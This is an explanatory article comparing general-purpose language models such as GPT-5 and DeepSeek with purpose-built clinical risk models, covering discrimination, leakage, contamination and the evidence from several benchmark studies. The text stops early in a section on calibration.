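# General-purpose language models for clinical risk prediction: safety and reliability compared with purpose-built models

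## What a clinical risk prediction is and two ways to make one

A clinical risk prediction is an estimated probability that a patient will have a defined outcome within a defined time, such as a 12% chance of dying in hospital or a 30% chance of returning within 30 days of discharge. Clinicians use these numbers to decide whom to test further or watch more closely, and when to start treatment. Researchers publish thousands of prediction models every year. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such models, lists the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, FRAX for fractures caused by osteoporosis and EuroSCORE II for heart surgery among the best known.

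All of these are purpose-built, meaning that someone fitted a model to data from patients whose outcomes were already known. Clinicians can now also paste a patient's details into a general-purpose model and ask it for a percentage. A general-purpose model is a large language model, such as GPT, Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek, that learned from broad text and can do many tasks. Whether a hospital can safely use its percentage in place of a purpose-built model's depends a good deal on how each model produces its percentage.

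### The four parts of a prediction

A figure such as "8%" is a clinical risk prediction only when four things are specified: the group of patients it applies to, the outcome, the time horizon within which the outcome has to occur, and the prediction time (the moment of the estimate, after which no new information may enter it). *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a 13-step guide, puts the patient group and the outcome in step one, along with who will use the model and what decision it will inform.

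*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes a warning system at Kaiser Permanente Northern California that illustrates all four parts. The patients are adults on general wards. The prediction time repeats every hour of the stay. The outcome is an unplanned transfer to the intensive care unit (ICU) or death on the ward, and the horizon is 12 hours.

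Staff act when a patient's predicted risk reaches a decision threshold, which Kaiser set at 8%. A specially trained nurse working remotely then reviews the chart and contacts the rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the physician. The physician may move the patient to the ICU early or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. According to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), an account by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the rapid-response nurse has three hours to act. Kaiser does not show ward staff the raw scores because it wanted to spare them frequent alarms. At this threshold, the system produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and identifies 49% of the patients who go on to deteriorate.

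Kaiser's 8% threshold determines how many unneeded reviews it accepts for each needed one. If the predictions are accurate, 8 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of exactly 8% will deteriorate and 92 will not, which means about 11.5 unneeded reviews for each needed one. If the true risk of those patients were 2%, Kaiser would be doing 49 unneeded reviews for each needed one without having decided to accept that many.

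The system seems to help patients. Kaiser introduced it at 19 hospitals in stages, and Escobar compared patients who crossed the alert threshold where the system was live with patients who crossed it where the system was not yet running. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the alerts were live. The programme also included rapid-response nurses on duty around the clock, so the lower risk cannot be attributed to the model alone.

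Changing one of the four parts can change how good a model looks. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar model built into Epic Systems' record software. Epic had tested it on events from the moment of the prediction onwards. The hospital's clinicians thought that an event in the next six hours left too little time to respond, so the researchers retested the model on events 6 to 18 hours ahead and found an AUROC of 0.70. (The AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The researchers judged this too weak to show clinicians the individual scores. Instead, they flagged patients above a cut-off, with a note that about one in five of them would need the rapid-response team or the ICU in the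 next 6 to 18 hours.

### Making a purpose-built model

Developers create a purpose-built model from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. The Kaiser model used 649,418 hospital stays between 2010 and 2013, of which 19,153, about 3%, included a deterioration.

The builders then choose the features, the information the model may use. Kaiser's include blood tests, vital signs, neurological status, and indices of acute and chronic illness. A Kaiser Permanente variable list also includes the season, the time of day and the hospital, so two patients with identical readings can get different risk estimates at different hospitals. Each feature has to be available at the time of prediction. Using a diagnosis code that staff assign after discharge would give the model information about how the stay went, an error known as leakage.

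Next comes fitting. The Kaiser model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature $x$ by a weight $b$, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

The software picks the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. In a plain logistic regression, this makes the average predicted risk across the patients used for fitting equal to the share who had the outcome. If 3% of them had it, the predictions average 3%.

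Finally, the builders test the model on patients who were not in its training data, because a model with many adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in that data and then fail on new patients. They can hold back part of the data for this test. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, instead used cross-validation, which makes fuller use of the data. They split their patients into ten parts and made predictions for each part with a model trained on the other nine. External validation, which uses patients from another place or period, is a harder test.

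Some methods are simpler than logistic regression, and others are more flexible. The simplest are point scores. For the National Early Warning Score, staff assign points for each vital sign, add them up, and call the rapid-response team if the total passes a limit. Hospitals had early warning systems by 1997, according to The Hospitalist. Gradient-boosted trees are more flexible than regression. The software builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the ones before. It can therefore learn relationships that nobody specified, such as a fast pulse mattering more when blood pressure is low. XGBoost and CatBoost are two common versions, and researchers often compare language models with one or the other.

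The most elaborate purpose-built models are networks pretrained on health records. *Will large language models transform clinical prediction?* (Yildiz, Nenadic and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual two steps. The network first learns general patterns from a large set of records, then gets further training on a particular outcome. One such model, BEHRT, takes a patient's diagnoses in order and estimates the likelihood of 301 conditions at future visits. Other researchers skip the further training and use the pretrained model to simulate the patient's future. In *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), the model receives a patient's history up to the prediction time and generates 20 possible continuations. The estimated risk is the share of continuations that reach the outcome, so if 3 of 20 end in death, the estimated risk of death is 15%. With only 20 runs, the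 estimate can change only in steps of five percentage points, which is too coarse for a threshold like Kaiser's.

Yildiz and colleagues call models like BEHRT "large language models" too, which can mislead readers. BEHRT was trained on patients' records, including their later diagnoses, whereas GPT was trained on broad text.

### How a chat model produces a percentage

A chat model takes text, so the first step is to turn the patient's record into text. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, used a template sentence that gives the patient's age, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and laboratory values with their units. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, used a list of named fields. Their invented sample patient is a 67-year-old man who arrives by ambulance short of breath, with a pulse of 118, a blood pressure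 of 96/58 and an oxygen saturation of 91%. Two of his three emergency visits in the past year ended in admission. Below the record is the question of whether this visit will also end in admission.

The obvious way to get a risk estimate from a language model is to ask for one. Gao and colleagues asked how likely a patient was to have a given diagnosis, such as sepsis, and used the percentage the model wrote. A clinician who asks in a chat window gets the same kind of answer.

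Researchers can also skip the writing. Before a language model produces each word, it assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researchers offer two lettered answers, A for yes and B for no, read off the scores $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, and convert them:

$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{e^{\ell_A/T}}{e^{\ell_A/T} + e^{\ell_B/T}}$$

The temperature, $T$, is a setting that spreads the probabilities out or squeezes them together. With scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives 73% and a temperature of 2 gives 62%. Changing the temperature changes every percentage except 50% but keeps the patients in the same order. Lee and colleagues used 1.07, which they took from a published configuration of the model.

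Both methods derive a number from the model's predictions about text. Gao and colleagues point out that language models produce probabilities over sequences of words and are not designed to output probabilities of particular outcomes. The number is not necessarily arbitrary, because the training text includes general facts about how common diseases are. But neither method compares it with what happened to patients at the hospital where the prediction is made. A logistic regression, in contrast, is fitted to observed patient outcomes.

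Asking in this way, with no solved examples in the prompt, is called zero-shot prompting. Few-shot prompting adds a few past patients and their outcomes. Brown and colleagues associate zero-shot prompting with an everyday clinician who sends a single query, and few-shot prompting with an advanced user whose software finds similar past patients (five in their study) and adds them to the prompt. Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, tried to predict which patients sent home from an emergency department would return and need admission within nine days. They gave the model up to three examples of patients who did and the same number of patients who did not. Half the patients in such a prompt have the outcome, compared with 1.25% of visits at the larger of their two sites, so the examples can show what a returning patient looks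 like but not how rare such patients are.

Fine-tuning, unlike either kind of prompt, changes the model's internal weights by continuing its training on labelled patients. A language model fine-tuned to predict a particular outcome is a purpose-built model for that outcome, even if it started as a general-purpose model. A model described as "zero-shot" may still have been trained on health records. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* uses the term for a model that had already learned from health records but had no extra training on the outcome being predicted.

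### The MIMIC datasets

Many comparisons of the two kinds of model use patients from MIMIC, a series of datasets from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The data are free to researchers who complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the current generation, which covers 2008 to 2019. Version 2.2 contains 431,231 hospital admissions of 180,733 patients, with laboratory results, medications, billing codes, discharge summaries and radiology reports. Patients died in hospital in 2.1% of all admissions and in 11.6% of ICU stays, so the average risk a model should predict depends on which patients are included, even within one hospital.

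The prediction tasks are now fairly standard. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) has three: death in hospital and a stay of more than seven days, both predicted from the first 24 hours, and readmission within 30 days, predicted from the whole admission. The 24-hour tasks must exclude information recorded later. Professional coders assign MIMIC's diagnosis codes after reading the signed notes, so Lee and colleagues removed all diagnoses stamped at discharge from their 24-hour tasks. Even a flawless result on MIMIC comes from the records of one hospital in Boston, which are now at least seven years old.

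### Two meanings of "specialised"

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a study in which Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and colleagues compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two specialised medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on all three tests, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. On 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini got 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On 500 items from HealthBench, which scores agreement with expert clinicians, GPT scored 88 out of 100 and OpenEvidence 62.6. In the third test, clinicians compared answers to 100 real queries from physicians without knowing which system had written them, and preferred those from the general models.

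The result is disputed. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and contaminated benchmarks. The peer reviewers had also worried that general models had seen the benchmark answers in training, so the researchers added the 100 real queries. Oermann stands by the study. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In blinded comparisons by 149 physicians, OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points, and none of the three general models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) won more often than it lost. However, the questions came from OpenEvidence's platform, and the company ran the surveys and paid the physicians.

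It hardly matters for risk prediction who is right, because neither study included a model like Kaiser's. OpenEvidence's makers specialised it by tuning a language model to answer clinicians' questions from the medical literature, while the Kaiser model's makers fitted theirs to hundreds of thousands of hospital stays with known outcomes. Some of the questions in Feng and colleagues' set concerned prognosis, but physicians graded the answers by preference, and nobody checked them against what later happened to a patient.

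### The case for substitution

The better case for using a general model is practical. Training a predictive model typically takes data on hundreds or thousands of patients (Bigan and Dufour, 2026, *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*), and for a rare disease those patients may not exist. Brown and colleagues take general models seriously because community hospitals may lack the data, computing power and staff to train their own. A general model needs no training data and can be used from the first patient. It can also read the free-text notes that models built on structured data leave out. Liu and colleagues chose return visits as their test partly because so much of the clinical reasoning about those patients is in the notes. Finally, a general model will attempt to predict any outcome the user can describe, while Kaiser's model predicts only one.

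*ClinicRealm*, a benchmark comparing recent language models with conventional models, disputes the common assumption among researchers that language models generally perform worse than locally trained predictors.

Some of the practical advantages of general models are smaller than they first appear. A small hospital can avoid training a model by using a published point score or a model that comes with its record software, although Holdsworth and colleagues still needed 6,232 local hospital stays to find out how well Epic's model worked. General models also take more time and computing to run. In Liu and colleagues' study, the conventional models trained in under three minutes on an ordinary processor and took about a millisecond per patient. The commercial language models took more than a second per patient and, at the larger site, used between 10,500 and 17,600 tokens per patient, depending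 on the number of examples. The hardest advantage to dismiss is that general models can read free text.

Yildiz and colleagues see similar promise in language models of every kind, but they also identify several problems. Existing methods poorly handle patients who drop out of the data or die of something else before the outcome can occur. Few models have been externally validated, many are poorly calibrated (their percentages do not match observed frequencies), and nobody has settled who is liable for an error. In 2025, the researchers concluded that language models were not yet transforming clinical prediction but might soon.

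Convenience does not make a percentage safe to act on. For a hospital to use a general model in place of a purpose-built one, four premises have to hold:

1. The model ranks patients well, so that those who will have the outcome mostly get higher risks than those who will not.
2. Its percentages mean what they say: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 8%, about 8 have the outcome.
3. Both of these hold at the hospital where staff will use the model, with its own patients, practices and records.
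4. The model's answers are repeatable, and the people who use it can catch its errors.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. A model that doubles every risk still puts patients in the right order, but using it at Kaiser's threshold would send nurses to patients whose real risk is 4%. A model could satisfy the first two premises in Boston but overestimate risk at a community hospital where fewer patients die. A logistic regression is repeatable, giving the same output for the same inputs, whereas a chat model that is right on average might put a patient's risk at 6% in the morning and 11% in the afternoon from the same record, and only the afternoon estimate would bring a nurse.

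## How well general models rank patients by risk

The first premise is that a general model ranks patients well. Researchers call this discrimination and usually measure it with the AUROC. How well general models discriminate compared with purpose-built models depends heavily on the outcome being predicted and on how many past patients the purpose-built model was trained on.

### Working out an AUROC by hand

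Suppose a model predicts the risk of death for six patients, two of whom later die:

| Patient | Predicted risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Died |
| B | 30% | Survived |
| C | 20% | Died |
| D | 10% | Survived |
| E | 5% | Survived |
| F | 2% | Survived |

Pair each patient who died with each patient who survived. Two deaths and four survivors make eight pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. Patient A's risk is higher than that of all four survivors. Patient C's is higher than those of D, E and F but lower than B's. The model has seven of the eight pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.875. A tied pair counts as half:

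$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{tied pairs}}{\text{patients with the outcome} \times \text{patients without it}}$$

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". At each possible decision threshold, the model flags some share of the patients with the outcome and some share of those without it. The curve plots the first share against the second. If each patient with the outcome is paired with each patient without it, the area under the curve equals the share of pairs in which the model gives the patient with the outcome the higher risk.

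Because the AUROC depends only on order, halving all six risks would leave it at 0.875. Bigan and Dufour therefore consider it suitable for deciding which patients to see first, but not for deciding how to treat a particular patient. The AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, while a hospital like Kaiser acts at only one.

### Rare outcomes and the precision-recall curve

A high AUROC can also overstate how useful a model is when the outcome is rare. If we add four more survivors to the table, each with a predicted risk of 1%, the model orders 15 of the 16 pairs correctly and the AUROC rises to 0.938. But the list is no more useful to a nurse working down it, because she would still reach patient B, who did not need her, before patient C, who did.

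Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. The precision-recall curve plots one against the other at every threshold. Researchers summarise it as the area under the curve (AUPRC) or as average precision, one way of calculating that area. In the example, precision is 1 out of 1 when the nurse reaches patient A and 2 out of 3 when she reaches patient C. The average precision is therefore 0.83, with or without the four extra survivors at the bottom of the list.

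Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of a patient group that has the outcome. At a given threshold, a model might flag 80% of the patients who will die and 10% of those who will not. In MIMIC's ICU stays, where 11.6% of patients died, about half of the flagged patients would die. Across all MIMIC admissions, where 2.1% died, only about 15% would, even though the model could have the same AUROC in both groups. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, so 0.30 would be poor where 27% of patients have the outcome and very good where 2% do.

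### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against boosted trees

In March 2025, Brown and colleagues published a negative result that later studies often cite. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees on two tasks. The first used records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center to predict which inpatients would go home within 24 hours. The second used emergency triage records from MIMIC to predict which patients would be in the ICU within 24 hours. They drew 1,500 patients at random from each dataset and asked GPT for a prediction and the likelihood that the prediction was correct.

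| Model | AUROC, discharge (Vanderbilt) | AUROC, ICU transfer (MIMIC) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.517 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4 with five similar patients in the prompt | 0.638 | 0.610 |
| Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.894 |

GPT-3.5 did little better than chance, and the five examples barely helped GPT-4. The published 95% intervals are very narrow (0.625 to 0.634 for GPT-4 on the Vanderbilt task). A standard formula would give a margin of at least about 0.03 either way for 1,500 patients. The tree-based models led by 0.22 and 0.29, so a wider interval would not change the result.

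GPT-4 trailed by more on the MIMIC task than on the Vanderbilt task, even though the Vanderbilt task was arguably less fair to general models. Apart from a few details such as age and insurance type, each Vanderbilt record consisted of 15 features from audit logs, which track how staff use the record software. The researchers chose those features because they had mattered most to boosted trees in a preliminary run. A language model also learns little from broad medical text about what audit-log activity implies about going home. The MIMIC task avoided these problems by using age, vital signs, means of arrival and previous hospital stays.

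According to Wang, You and colleagues (2025) in *REACT-LLM*, the earlier *ClinicalBench* (2024) compared general and medical language models with conventional models on three prognostic tasks, and the language models consistently did worse regardless of their size, the prompt or fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues noted, however, that GPT was improving from one release to the next, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

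### ClinicRealm and free-text notes

The most serious challenge to these results is *ClinicRealm*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026. It tested 15 GPT-style models, including GPT-5 and several versions of DeepSeek, along with 11 conventional models and 5 BERT-type models. BERT-type models are older and far smaller language models. GatorTron, the strongest of the five, has 345 million parameters (adjustable weights), while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. BERT-type models count as purpose-built because researchers add a classifier to them and fine-tune them on labelled patient data.

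In the test closest to hospital use, the models predicted death in hospital from notes that doctors and nurses wrote in the first 24 hours. The notes came from MIMIC-III, an older dataset from the same Boston hospital. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.908, GPT-5 0.898 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Think 0.884, all zero-shot. GatorTron, fine-tuned on thousands of patients, had 0.880.

DeepSeek-R1's lead of 0.028 is uncertain because the test set had only 200 patients, of whom 20 died, although the developers describe the lead as significant. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives 20 × 180 = 3,600 pairs, and the lead amounts to about 100 of them. A single patient who died could account for the whole difference if one model ranked that patient above 100 more survivors than the other did. A standard formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.09 for DeepSeek-R1's score.

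Each kind of model also had an advantage in the comparison. GatorTron's pretraining text included MIMIC-III notes. However, the general models could receive up to 8,192 tokens of input, while GatorTron's input was cut off at 512, or roughly 400 words, so it may have missed most of a long day's notes. The safest reading is that the two kinds of model tied, which is still impressive for the general models because they had no training on the outcome.

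General models had a clearer lead in predicting readmission within 30 days from the discharge summary. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 0.876 and GPT-5 scored 0.863, compared with 0.760 for GatorTron. With 53 readmissions among the 200 test patients, this gap is harder to attribute to chance, although GatorTron was again limited to 512 tokens. The developers also counted deaths within 30 days of discharge as readmissions, so the models were partly predicting mortality, which general models tend to do well.

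A model could rank patients well for one outcome and poorly for another, even when it used the same notes. In an earlier version of *ClinicRealm*, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest AUROC of any model for death (0.976) but only 0.582 for readmission, where DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.873.

### Leakage and contamination

ClinicRealm reports its highest scores on a task in which models read complete discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and judged whether the patient had died during the stay. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached an AUROC of 0.979 and GPT-5 0.976. These scores don't measure prediction, because the summaries were written after the outcome was known.

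Doctors write a discharge summary after the stay is over. The developers deleted words that state the outcome, such as "expired" and "deceased", but a summary can still reveal a death in many other ways, such as recording that the team stopped treatment and moved to comfort care, or lacking the usual list of medicines to take home. This is leakage, because the text doesn't exist until the outcome is known. *ClinicRealm* acknowledges this and calls the task document classification. Anyone who reads the 0.979 in its results as the accuracy of an early warning would be badly misled. In the earlier version, even Gemma-3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.966 on this task.

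Contamination of the training data is a different problem. If a general model's training text included the test patients' records, the model might reproduce outcomes from that text. Researchers have used MIMIC for years, and the companies behind closed models do not publish what they trained them on. ClinicRealm compared dates to assess the risk, and outsiders can do little more.

A model's test scores are inflated if its input includes the discharge summary or its training data include the test patients. Neither advantage exists in clinical use, because nobody has written the discharge summary on a patient's first day and the training data do not include future patients.

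One way to avoid contamination is to test on records that were never public. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built their tests from 668,331 notes at NYU Langone Health. They tested 14 models zero-shot on five tasks: readmission, death in hospital, length of stay, coding of other illnesses, and whether an insurer would deny the claim. GPT-4o averaged 0.595. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the 14, scored 0.942 on death in hospital and between 0.604 and 0.711 on the other four tasks. The researchers' own model, Lang1-1B, averaged 0.852 after fine-tuning on the hospital's notes. It scored highest on all five tasks, though its lead on death in hospital was only 0.017.

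Eric Oermann is an author of both this paper and the *Nature Medicine* study that found general models better than specialised tools at answering medical questions. The two results are compatible. Jiang and colleagues suspect that general models predict death well because published case reports and medical literature describe the signs of approaching death in detail. There is much less public text about which patients will be readmitted within a month or which claims an insurer will refuse.

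The NYU results also weaken what looked like the best practical argument for general models, their ability to read free text, because purpose-built models can read it too. An earlier NYU model, fine-tuned on notes, had beaten models built on structured data by 5 to 15 percentage points of AUROC. Giving the general models the full notes instead of the first 512 tokens made no statistically significant difference, so short input was not the reason they did badly at NYU.

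### Structured records

Purpose-built models usually outperform general-purpose models by a wide margin when the input is codes, laboratory values and vital signs and they have thousands of patients to learn from. To test predictions of death in hospital, *ClinicRealm* gave the models MIMIC-IV measurements from the whole stay. AdaCare, a network designed for sequences of health-record data, scored 0.943 after training on 8,750 patients, while GPT-5 scored 0.813. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 17 of the 200 test patients died, and the earlier version of the benchmark reports a standard deviation of 0.035 for AdaCare's score. Both scores also depend on measurements from the end of the stay, so they don't show how well either model would predict death on the first day.

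GPT-5 did not necessarily rank patients better when given more information. For readmission, it scored 0.863 from the discharge summary alone, 0.657 from structured data alone and 0.738 from both together. A clinician who pastes in the whole chart might therefore get a worse ranking than one who pastes in only the summary.

Not every conventional model did well on ClinicRealm's structured data. In the earlier version of *ClinicRealm*, XGBoost had an AUROC of only 0.646 for death after training on the full dataset, well below GPT-4o. This is strangely low, given that XGBoost reached 0.909 for deaths among MIMIC-III ICU patients in tests by Wang and colleagues. The two studies prepared their data differently, and ClinicRealm's preparation may have suited neural networks better than tree-based models such as XGBoost. Whether a general model "beats machine learning" can depend on which conventional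 model the researchers pick and how well they set it up.

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on structured data, with 15 language models, 6 conventional methods and 7 outcomes. The patients were adults who spent at least a day in the ICU. The models received diagnoses and procedures, along with medicines, vital signs and laboratory results from the first 24 hours. The conventional models learned from 6,600 patients with default settings, and the test set had 600. These are four of the seven outcomes, on MIMIC-III:

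| Outcome | Prevalence | Best conventional model (AUROC) | Best language model (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 27.0% | XGBoost, 0.909 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.870 |
| Stay of more than 14 days | 29.1% | Logistic regression, 0.855 | Gemini Pro, 0.712 |
| Sepsis in the ICU | 46.9% | Random forest, 0.823 | Qwen3-235B, 0.689 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 13.6% | Logistic regression, 0.733 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.523 |

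The general models again came closest to the conventional models when predicting death. In the baseline comparison, they outperformed the conventional models only on AUPRC for early ICU admission, where a Gemini Flash model scored 0.854 and the best conventional model scored 0.847. Nearly 70% of patients were admitted early to the ICU.

When predicting readmission, 13 of the 15 language models scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank patients in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues do not explain this, but one plausible reason is that the language models gave the sickest patients the highest risk of readmission. Many of those patients died in hospital and so could not be readmitted. A model trained on past outcomes can learn this pattern.

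Better prompts helped somewhat, but no prompting method made a language model outperform the conventional models on any outcome. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised Gemini Pro's AUROC for readmission by 0.077, and asking DeepSeek-R1 to reason step by step raised its AUROC by 0.091. Step-by-step reasoning does not reliably help, though. In *GLoC-EHR*, it lowered the AUROC of two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-1.7B, which were already far below every trained model.

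Most of this evidence comes from very sick patients at one hospital in Boston. Markus and Seinen used records from Dutch general practices instead in *Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models*, presented to the health-data research network OHDSI in 2025. They predicted dementia within five years for 30,985 people aged 55 to 85, of whom 2.29% developed it. They also predicted heart failure or stroke within five years for 9,109 people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, of whom 6.81% had one or the other.

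The language model, Qwen3-30B, and the purpose-built model, a LASSO, received the same short record of each patient's age, sex and which of 47 conditions and medicines applied. The LASSO is a logistic regression that drops features that add little. The researchers trained it on three quarters of the patients and tested both models on the rest. For dementia, the LASSO had an AUROC of 0.841 and Qwen3-30B had 0.742. For heart failure or stroke, the figures were 0.779 and 0.684.

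The dementia test set contained about 177 cases, far more than the 20 deaths in ClinicRealm's notes test, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The language model may have scored lower partly because it often repeated similar percentages, and a tied pair of patients counts for only half a point. The study also used a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, chosen partly for speed, and gave it a list of codes with no free text. It therefore doesn't show how well the best general model would do with a doctor's notes.

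### When there are few patients to learn from

General models have their clearest advantage when the purpose-built model has very little training data. *ClinicRealm* also trained its conventional models on just ten patients, five with the outcome and five without. For predicting death in MIMIC-IV, the best of them was again AdaCare, now with an AUROC of 0.800, while GPT-4o reached 0.860. *ClinicRealm* labels GPT-4o's score zero-shot, but the prompt included example cases, and without them GPT-4o scored 0.762. The ranges around 0.800 and 0.860 also overlap considerably, given standard deviations of 0.063 for AdaCare and 0.039 for GPT-4o in the earlier version.

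In ClinicRealm, ten patients were also enough to train a strong model on a dataset of COVID-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan. CatBoost reached 0.994 for predicting death, which left general models almost no room to do better.

Bigan and Dufour studied small samples more thoroughly. They compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B with five conventional methods on three datasets, which covered death within 30 days in 1,205 patients with sepsis, spread to the lymph nodes in 462 patients with stomach cancer, and the subtype of acute leukaemia in 584 patients. Only the sepsis task involves predicting a future event; the other two are closer to diagnosis. To reduce the risk that the language models had already seen the data, the researchers chose datasets published after each model's training data ended.

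The researchers trained every conventional model on 10, 20 or 50 patients and put the same patients, with their outcomes, into the language models' prompts. They then tested all the models on 400 other patients and repeated this with nine different training samples. On average, the language models did better with fewer than 50 training patients. With 10, they ranked patients by risk about as well as the conventional models did with 50, and their results depended much less on which patients were in the training sample. In the sepsis data, where about one patient in six died, a sample of ten might contain only one death.

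The study's most informative test examined where the language models' advantage comes from. The researchers replaced names such as "creatinine" with codes such as "C1", rescaled the values, and changed "dies" and "survives" to 1 and 0. This removed the medical meaning from the examples but kept their statistical pattern. The language models' performance fell to the level of the conventional models. Their advantage therefore came from medical knowledge in their training text, not from a better way of finding patterns in ten patients.

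Both authors work at TinyPred, a Paris company, and may have a commercial interest in prediction from small samples. But their design is careful, and the result agrees with ClinicRealm's. The result matters most for rare diseases and in the first weeks of a new disease. For common outcomes such as death or readmission, even a small hospital quickly collects data on more than 50 patients.

### Models newer than GPT-5

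Comparisons of this kind come out well after the models they test. ClinicRealm ran its language models in April and September 2025 and was published in April 2026. A few studies have since tested newer general models, with results that vary widely by task.

In *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored close to chance at predicting which patients would develop epilepsy after a head injury, with an AUROC of 0.589. Conventional classifiers did substantially better when trained on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts text. The records evidently contained predictive information that GPT-5.2 did not turn into a good ranking when asked directly.

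General-purpose models also do worse than purpose-built ones when measurements are taken at irregular times. *TRIAGE* (2026) compared zero-shot language models with networks designed for such data. GPT-5.1 scored 7.0 points lower in AUPRC (on a scale of 100) than one of these networks, GRU-D, on the P12 dataset and 47.3 points lower on P19. Larger language models did better than smaller ones but still did much worse than these networks.

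General models have matched purpose-built models by AUROC on other tasks. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions* (2026), GPT-5.4 predicted the spread of cancer to the lymph nodes with an AUROC of 0.749 to 0.764, compared with 0.759 for logistic regression. Its average precision was lower, at 0.333 to 0.350 against 0.387, which means the patients it ranked highest were less likely to have lymph node spread. Scores varied a good deal between test samples, so the difference in precision may not be real.

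Given brain scans as well as clinical data, GPT-5 also did about as well as an established point score and a conventional model in *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2026). In *MedJev*, the language model of that name scored 0.926 zero-shot at predicting death in hospital and XGBoost scored 0.902, a difference that could be due to chance. But XGBoost scored 0.064 higher at predicting admission from the emergency department.

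Newer models have clearly improved on GPT-4's 0.602, at least for predicting death, but they have not closed the gap everywhere. These scores date from 2025 and early 2026 and are probably not a limit, since developers keep releasing stronger models.

The first premise holds for predicting death in hospital, where the best general models come close to purpose-built ones and sometimes match them. It mostly fails for readmission and length of stay when the purpose-built model was trained on data from thousands of local patients. The table shows which kind of model performed better, by type of data and number of labelled patients. It excludes ClinicRealm's classification of finished records.

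| Data | Labelled patients for the purpose-built model | Which kind led | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 10 to 20 | General, on most tasks | Bigan and Dufour; *ClinicRealm*, except on the Tongji COVID-19 data |
| Structured | About 50 | Roughly level | Bigan and Dufour |
| Structured | Thousands | Purpose-built, narrowly for death in some studies and widely for most other outcomes | Brown and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Markus and Seinen; *ClinicRealm* |
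| Notes, death in hospital | Thousands or more | Roughly level | *ClinicRealm*, first-day notes; Jiang and colleagues |
| Notes, readmission | Thousands | General, against models limited to 512 tokens | *ClinicRealm* |
| Notes, readmission | Up to 362,259 discharge notes | Purpose-built | Jiang and colleagues |
| Notes and structured data together, readmission | Thousands | Purpose-built (0.822 against GPT-5's 0.738) | *ClinicRealm* |

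## Whether the stated percentages match what happens

Calibration is how closely a model's percentages match how often the outcome occurs. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, for example by giving percentages that are far too high. When researchers have checked general-purpose models' predictions about patients, calibration has usually been poor, though a hospital that knows its own patients' outcomes can correct much of the error.

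### What calibration means

Nobody can check one prediction on its own, because a patient with a predicted 20% risk of death either dies or survives, and both outcomes are compatible with 20%. Researchers therefore check groups of patients, and a model can pass a loose check but fail a stricter one.

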